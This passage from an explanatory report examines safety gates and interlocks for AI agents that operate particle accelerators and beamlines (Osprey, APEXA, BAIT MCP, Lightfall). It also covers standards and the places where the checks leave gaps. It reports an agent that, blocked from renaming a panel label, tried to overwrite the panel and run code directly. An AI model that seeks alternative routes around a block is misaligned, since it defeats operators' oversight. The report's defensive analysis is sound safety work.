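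The nine models were labelling texts, not reviewing tool calls, so the correlation for a gate could be higher or lower. The company can measure it by giving both judges the same hazardous requests and counting how often both miss the hazard. The company should also count false blocks, because if each judge wrongly blocks 10% of harmless calls, the pair could block up to 20%.

ISO/IEC TR 5469 recommends combining redundancy with diversity, for example through different development teams, training data, labelling rules or types of AI. For the company, the most useful difference is probably in the information each check uses. A false claim in a support form might mislead the judge, but it won't affect an exact rule that uses the hosting provider's records. Both checks could still fail together if the judge relied on the same records and those were wrong.

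### What a proof of the gate's code adds

For exact rules, the company can go beyond sampling and use formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program has a stated property for every input the proof covers. A separate program checks each step of the proof. An attacker gains nothing by finding an unusual request if the proof already covers it.

Such proofs have been too expensive for most software. Verifying seL4, the small core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

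A gate with a few exact rules is a far smaller program, so it is a better candidate for proof. The company could try to prove that the gate never approves the deletion of a volume on the live list, whatever the request contains, and that it refuses whenever it can't read the list.

A proof, however, holds only for the inputs it covers. If it covers only requests that name up to 100 tables, the gate could still mishandle one that names 101. Trying to prove Ariane 5's software correct for every possible speed would have exposed the overflow, but a proof limited to Ariane 4's range of speeds would have succeeded and missed it.

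Like Ray's proofs about exact rules, a proof of the code assumes that the records are correct and that no action can bypass the gate. If the gate uses a model to detect private information in a message, a proof can show that the gate acts on the model's output, but not that the output is correct. Someone still has to read the property being proved, because an agent that writes both the code and the property could prove something true but useless, such as that the gate refuses requests with an empty name.

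The company therefore still needs its nightly proof test of the installed gate.

### Functional-safety standards for AI

IEC 61508 predates AI agents, and some functional-safety standards forbid AI in safety functions. ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), was written to address this gap. It is a technical report, so it offers guidance but sets no requirements. The UK standards body lists it as current.

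It sorts AI by how a safety system uses it:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example at the company |
|---|---|---|
| A | Part of the working safety function | A model that judges each deletion |
| B | Used only to develop the safety function | A model that writes the gate's code |
| C | Outside the safety function, but with an indirect effect on it | A careful agent that makes fewer hazardous calls |
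| D | Unable to affect the safety function, because of sufficient separation | An agent that can't alter the gate or its records |

It also sorts the technology into three classes. Engineers can develop Class I with existing safety standards, and Class II with additional methods. According to the report, no known methods would reduce the risk enough for Class III. Deep-learning models are likely to be in Class II or III, and a large language model that judges arbitrary requests would be hard to place in Class II.

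At level D, existing safety standards are enough for all three classes. This gives the company a practical reason to keep the agent separate from the gate and to use exact rules for the deletions it can't tolerate. It can then develop the gate by established methods, even if no one understands the agent. The agent would still affect how many hazardous calls reach the gate, so the company should not assume full separation when it estimates the demand rate.

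AI and functional-safety specialists are jointly writing a successor, the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, according to BSI, the UK standards body. The first part sets requirements for use alongside existing safety standards, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from DIN, the German standards body. The third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, contains worked examples and was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026.

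## AI agents that operate accelerators today

Several laboratories let AI agents change accelerator settings on machines whose interlocks also protect people. Most published examples come from light sources, where electrons circling in a storage ring give off X-rays that travel down beamlines to experiments around the ring. Some agents run a single beamline, moving its samples and detectors, and others work on the accelerator that supplies every beamline.

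The Advanced Light Source (ALS) in Berkeley, California, has more than 40 beamlines and a control system with over 230,000 channels, which are named values, such as a magnet's current, that software can read and in some cases write. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments at a Large-Scale User Facility* (Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues, 2025) reports that losing the beam disrupts dozens of experiments, usually for at least 30 minutes and sometimes for several hours. A wrong setting can therefore waste hours of experiment time even if nobody is in danger.

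### Osprey

Osprey is a platform from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory that connects language models to accelerator control systems. The first version at the Advanced Light Source (ALS) drew up a complete plan before it called any tool, listing each step and the results it depended on. Operators could inspect and change the plan. If a step needed a program, the model wrote one, and an operator could review the code before it ran. The ALS required an operator's approval for every write to the control system.

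Hellert (2026), in *Safety Architectures for Agentic AI in High-Stakes Accelerator Control*, divides Osprey's protection into four layers:

1. The model produces only text, in an isolated environment without direct access to the control system.
2. People approve plans, code and individual writes.
3. Every write goes through one interface, which checks that the channel is on a permitted list and the value is within bounds, and also applies rate limits.
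4. Generated programs run in restricted environments behind network gateways.

By May 2026 the Berkeley team had retired its own planning software. *Status of Osprey* (Hellert, Martino and colleagues) explains that coding agents change significantly within weeks, too fast for a small team to keep up with. Osprey now takes an agent developed elsewhere, currently Anthropic's Claude Code, and surrounds it with checks and connections that each laboratory controls. A laboratory can replace the agent without changing the checks, much as the company with the customer database could change its model without changing its gate.

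### From a sentence to a changed magnet

Osprey's *Architecture Overview* traces a typical request through the current version. An operator wants to adjust a corrector, a small magnet that nudges the beam sideways:

1. The operator types "Bump the horizontal corrector at sector 3 by 0.5 A".
2. A second agent searches a database for the right channel and returns `SR03C:COR:H1:CURRENT`.
3. The main agent reads that channel, which is at 1.2 amperes, and requests a write of 1.7.
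4. A program checks that the master switch for writes is on.
5. Another program compares 1.7 with the channel's minimum, maximum and largest permitted step.
6. The operator sees the question "Write 1.7 A to SR03C:COR:H1:CURRENT?" and approves.
7. The connector, which translates requests for the control system, checks the limits again, sends the new value and confirms it.

The gate formed by steps 4 to 6 would have trouble catching a mistake in step 2. If the second agent returned the neighbouring corrector, 1.7 amperes would probably be within that magnet's limits too, so the operator would have to notice a wrong digit in the channel's name. The question also leaves out the old value, so it doesn't show how large the change is.

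Agents do make this kind of mistake. *Lightfall* (Pandolfi, Guenzing and colleagues, 2026) describes a different control platform being tested at an ALS beamline. On 4 May 2026, a scientist asked its agent to build a control panel for moving samples. The agent marked one of its device choices as uncertain but matched the name "LL Z" to the wrong device without warning. The scientist found and corrected both choices.

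### What Osprey's checks leave open

Osprey keeps writes off until a laboratory turns them on, and a laboratory can block every channel that isn't in its limits database. Osprey's *Add a Connector* gives the example of a motor that may move between −100 and 100, by at most 2 per write. The step limit prevents one large jump, but 100 permitted steps could still take the motor from one end to the other, so rate limits are useful too.

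The database also limits each channel separately, so two magnets could each be within their limits but together steer the beam into the wall of its pipe. Preventing that requires a rule about their combined settings, or a machine protection system that reacts to the lost beam.

Some settings weaken the approval gate. A laboratory can require approval every time, skip it, or choose "selective" approval, which asks Claude to decide whether a request needs approval. The laboratory can't count selective approval as an independent check, because the model helps determine whether a person reviews its requests.

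The agent can also write and run a program. The master switch covers these programs, but the check in step 5 applies only to single writes. If the program uses the connector, the connector still checks the limits. An earlier version, described in Osprey's *Control System Integration*, decided whether a program needed approval by searching its text for commands such as `epics.caput(`. That search could miss a program that sent the same instruction in an unexpected way.

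A network gateway is harder to evade. Osprey can use one gateway for reading and another for writing, and a program that can reach only the read gateway can't change a setting, no matter how it is written. This protection depends on the laboratory closing every other connection to the control system.

### What Osprey's papers measured

The best-documented experiment involved insertion devices, rows of magnets in the ALS storage ring that make the beam produce X-rays. The gap between the magnets is adjustable. A user asked Osprey to find the range of gaps used in the last three days, move each device from its widest gap to its narrowest and back, and measure the height of the beam at 30 points along the way. The aim was to see whether the height depended on whether the gap was closing or opening.

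Osprey found the channels, retrieved the old data, wrote the control program, ran the scan and plotted the results. The direction made no significant difference, as expected. Hellert and colleagues say preparation took a few minutes, compared with several hours for an expert writing the program by hand, and describe this as a hundredfold saving. The measurement still took about an hour, so if preparation fell from five hours to three minutes, the whole job would be about six times faster.

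This shows that an agent can carry out a long procedure on a working accelerator. The comparison is based on one task and an estimate of the manual effort, not a series of timed trials. The paper states that Osprey strictly upheld the operators' safety constraints, but it doesn't report any attempts to make the agent break them.

The status paper by Hellert and colleagues describes two more cases. At SLAC's X-ray laser, Osprey set up an optimization program that substantially improved the intensity of the X-ray pulses, though the paper gives no figure. Setting up such a run by hand can take an operator 15 minutes. At Fermilab, Osprey compared logbook entries with live readings and found within minutes that an old explanation for a fault didn't fit the machine's current configuration, which Fermilab's experts confirmed. Osprey only read and interpreted data in the Fermilab case, so it isn't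 evidence about the safety of writes.

Seven US Department of Energy accelerator facilities had deployed Osprey by May 2026, though ATAP News' *The Multi-Office Particle Accelerator Team* reports eight. Neither count shows how many facilities let the agent write to the control system.

### The Advanced Photon Source strategy

The Advanced Photon Source (APS), a larger light source near Chicago, uses Osprey on its accelerator and several other agents on its beamlines. In *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (September 2026), Du, Yin and colleagues at the APS recommend that laboratories treat an agent as "a fallible operator rather than as a safety controller". A prompt can describe a limit, but the model may misread or misapply it, so laboratories must not rely on the agent to enforce physical limits.

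They want those limits in the hardware's firmware or in the control system wherever possible, and otherwise in fixed code inside the tools. The limits cover how far and how fast a motor may travel, how long an exposure may last, and which combinations of instrument states are forbidden. A request outside the limits should fail before it reaches the hardware. Existing machine protection systems and the human operator can still override the agent.

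Du and colleagues consider a dedicated gateway the most robust place to enforce the boundary between reading and writing. The gateway would let agents read a chosen set of channels and write only to the channels a particular task needs. Neither changing the agent's code nor running a script that opens its own connection would bypass the restriction.

One APS system has its limits in the tools. *APEXA* (2026) describes an agent for X-ray diffraction experiments that can choose among 61 tools, 13 of them for the control system. Before any motor command, code on the server runs five checks:

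- whether the motor has reached a limit switch;
- whether the target is within the permitted range;
- whether the move covers more than half of that range;
- whether the speed is within bounds;
- whether a continuous movement would last too long.

The model can't skip these checks when it uses the motor tools. The paper also includes an adversarial safety suite, and adversarial tests give better grounds for trusting a check than ordinary use does.

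Du and colleagues describe another safeguard in APEXA: each of five specialist agents has access only to the tools for its own job, so the agent that moves motors can't overwrite files. But the paper *APEXA* reports that the deployed system runs a single agent with access to all 61 tools. The two descriptions may refer to different versions. A laboratory would have to check which version it was running before counting this separation as protection.

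### A beamline interlock made from a queue

Many APS beamlines run experiments through the Bluesky Queue Server, which carries out scans one after another. Everything that moves the hardware has to go through a single slot in this program. BAIT MCP, a small server written at the APS, passes an agent's requests to the queue and has no other connection to the instrument.

The agent can read a motor's position even during a scan, because reads run in the background. Moving the motor requires the slot, which a running scan already occupies, so the Queue Server rejects the request. The agent therefore can't spoil a measurement by moving something partway through, whatever it has concluded about the task.

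This is an interlock in the sense used for accelerators, and its one condition is that no scan is running. It also fails safely if BAIT MCP can't reach the Queue Server, because the agent gets an error and nothing moves. But it doesn't check whether a move is sensible. Once the scan ends, the queue would accept a request to drive the motor into a wall unless another check stopped it.

Du and colleagues note that the interlock checks only what passes through the queue, so it can't stop a second program, a command sent directly to the control system, or a person moving the motor by hand. In the terms used for the company's database, it lacks complete mediation. They recommend putting a lock as close to the hardware as possible and requiring every program to hold it before moving anything.

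An agent blocked by one check may try another route. In a session with Pandolfi and colleagues' system, a check blocked the agent from renaming a label on a control panel. The agent then tried to overwrite the panel by other means and to run code directly. Further checks blocked both attempts, and the agent stopped to ask the user. The rename would have been harmless, but a single check on the first route would not have stopped the agent.

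The second limit is that BAIT MCP has no human approval step, so a request to set a device or run a scan takes effect as soon as the queue accepts it. Du and colleagues left this step out deliberately. They want approval to happen in the software that runs the agent, where the operator can see it, and they worry that separate approval steps in every tool server would be inconsistent.

Leaving approval to the agent's software is a reasonable way to avoid repeated prompts, which people learn to approve by habit. But the interlock's default is then unsafe. If someone connects a new agent whose software lacks an approval step, the hardware will move without review. The server could instead refuse any write that didn't carry proof of approval, such as the single-use grant described earlier. The operator would still approve in one place, and if someone forgot to set up the approval step, the server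 would block the agent's writes.

### Isolated beamlines and a shared accelerator

The APS can limit the damage from an agent's mistake by isolating each beamline. Each beamline has its own tools, procedures and approval rules, and the queue lets only one operation at a time move its hardware. A bad command might ruin a sample or a day's measurements, but the other beamlines keep running.

The accelerator has no such boundary. It has a single control system with a few million channels, and every beamline depends on the same beam, so Du and colleagues rely on gated write authority there. Most uses of Osprey at the APS are read-only. When a task allows writes, Osprey checks each one against a list of permitted channels and that channel's limits.

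The accelerator also has no single queue, and Osprey doesn't yet arbitrate between agents that try to change the same equipment. Suppose two agents each read a magnet's current as 1.2 amperes and try to raise it by 0.5. Each writes 1.7, which is within limits, and both report success, but the current has risen by only 0.5 amperes instead of 1.0. Du and colleagues say the lack of arbitration hasn't been a practical problem because so few tasks are allowed to write, but they expect to need arbitration as agents become more numerous and autonomous.

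They also hope to let beamline users adjust some accelerator settings, for instance to make small shifts in the beam near their own experiment. That would weaken the isolation, because a beamline agent could then affect equipment shared with other beamlines. For questions that only require accelerator data, they want beamline agents to have read access without write access.

### Whether an agent can reach the personnel protection system

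None of these accounts describes an agent that can change, bypass or reset a personnel protection system. Pandolfi and colleagues are the most explicit, placing their agent and its tools outside the systems that protect people and equipment. Independent hardware controls radiation and access to enclosures, and it blocks unsafe commands whether they come from a person or a model.

An agent may still send requests that such hardware has to refuse. Pandolfi and colleagues' platform handles shutters in the same way as motors and detectors. If an agent asked to open a beam shutter while someone was in the room behind it, the personnel protection system would have to keep the shutter closed. The agents' own checks have a different purpose:

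| What is at risk | Main protection | What the agent's own checks add |
|---|---|---|
| People | Independent radiation and access interlocks | Fewer unsafe requests |
| Equipment | Limits in the device controllers; machine protection | Earlier refusal of bad settings |
| Beam time and data | The agent's checks, the scan queue and human approval | Most of the protection |

The evidence for this separation comes mostly from how the systems are designed. At SLAC, as described earlier, the safety controllers exchange only limited messages with the control network, so an agent on that network would have few ways to influence them. But the papers on Osprey and on Pandolfi and colleagues' platform don't report a test of whether an agent's account could reach the personnel protection system. A laboratory that gives an agent write access should run that test on its own network, since a forgotten connection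 wouldn't appear in the design.

An agent can also affect these systems without having access to them. If it often steers the beam badly, the containment and machine protection systems have to act more often, and each time, a hidden fault could keep them from working.

### The case for a fixed safety layer

*Industry Needs for ML in Safety Critical Systems* (Servan-Schreiber and Lacaze, 2026), a talk SLAC hosted in July 2026 with a speaker from the company Transmutex, argues that the usual way of deploying machine learning is "untenable" in accelerators, reactors and similar plants. These systems have to respond within strict time limits, use formally verified interlocks and leave records that a regulator can follow, and they have little tolerance for components whose reasoning nobody can inspect. The talk does not represent SLAC policy.

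The proposal allows machine learning in such plants, but only a deterministic safety layer may enforce limits. A model may suggest actions under three conditions: the model must act much more slowly than the machine can react, a simulation must test every action before anyone sees it, and the safety layer must approve the action before it reaches the plant. Automation would move from giving advice to supervised and then autonomous operation only as evidence accumulated.

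The slow pace gives the protection system time to respond between actions. If a model changed one setting a second, a system that shuts off the beam in 200 microseconds would have 5,000 times as long as it needs before the next change. Like a fast halt, a slow pace helps with a series of small errors but not with a single bad action.

Simulation could catch problems that limits on single channels miss, such as the two magnets that are each within bounds but together misdirect the beam. The documented steps for an Osprey write don't include a simulation. One would add protection only where it matches the real machine, so Servan-Schreiber and Lacaze ask for accurate historical data, a validated simulator and experienced operators. They draw on work at the Paul Scherrer Institute, a Swiss laboratory, and at nuclear fuel plants, but their published abstract contains no measurements.

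### The operating record so far

At the APS, most of the reported work with Osprey involves finding faults. In one case, the agent counted how often each beam position monitor had stopped responding in two years of records, so staff could repair the worst ones first. In another, it triggered fast measurements to trace an unwanted 60-hertz movement of the beam, and found a magnet power supply that staff have scheduled for inspection.

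The agent also changes magnet settings to measure the quality of the beam in the injector, the part of the accelerator that feeds the storage ring. It selects the configuration and starts an existing, validated program, which controls the magnets. This gives the agent far fewer ways to go wrong than in the ALS experiment, where the agent wrote the control program.

Pandolfi and colleagues report that on 19 May 2026 a scientist started an automated scan on real beamline hardware with a single request to an AI agent. Large motor moves require confirmation, and the team hasn't yet established when the agent could safely act unattended. The team tested the panel-building feature on about 10 to 20 requests, with a developer present to step in.

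The record is limited partly because laboratories have few chances to experiment on a machine that others depend on. Hellert (2026) made this point about Osprey at the same SLAC meeting and also noted the high operational risk.

The Osprey papers and the APS strategy don't report how many writes agents have made, how many the checks refused, how often an operator approved a wrong one, or how much beam time has been lost to agents' mistakes. They describe no accident caused by an agent, but without the number of writes, that is weak evidence that the risk is low. As with the judge's miss rate, showing that fewer than 1 write in 1,000 goes wrong would take about 3,000 representative writes without an error. Laboratories could collect these figures without new experiments, because Osprey already logs the agent's interactions, its control-system operations and any errors.
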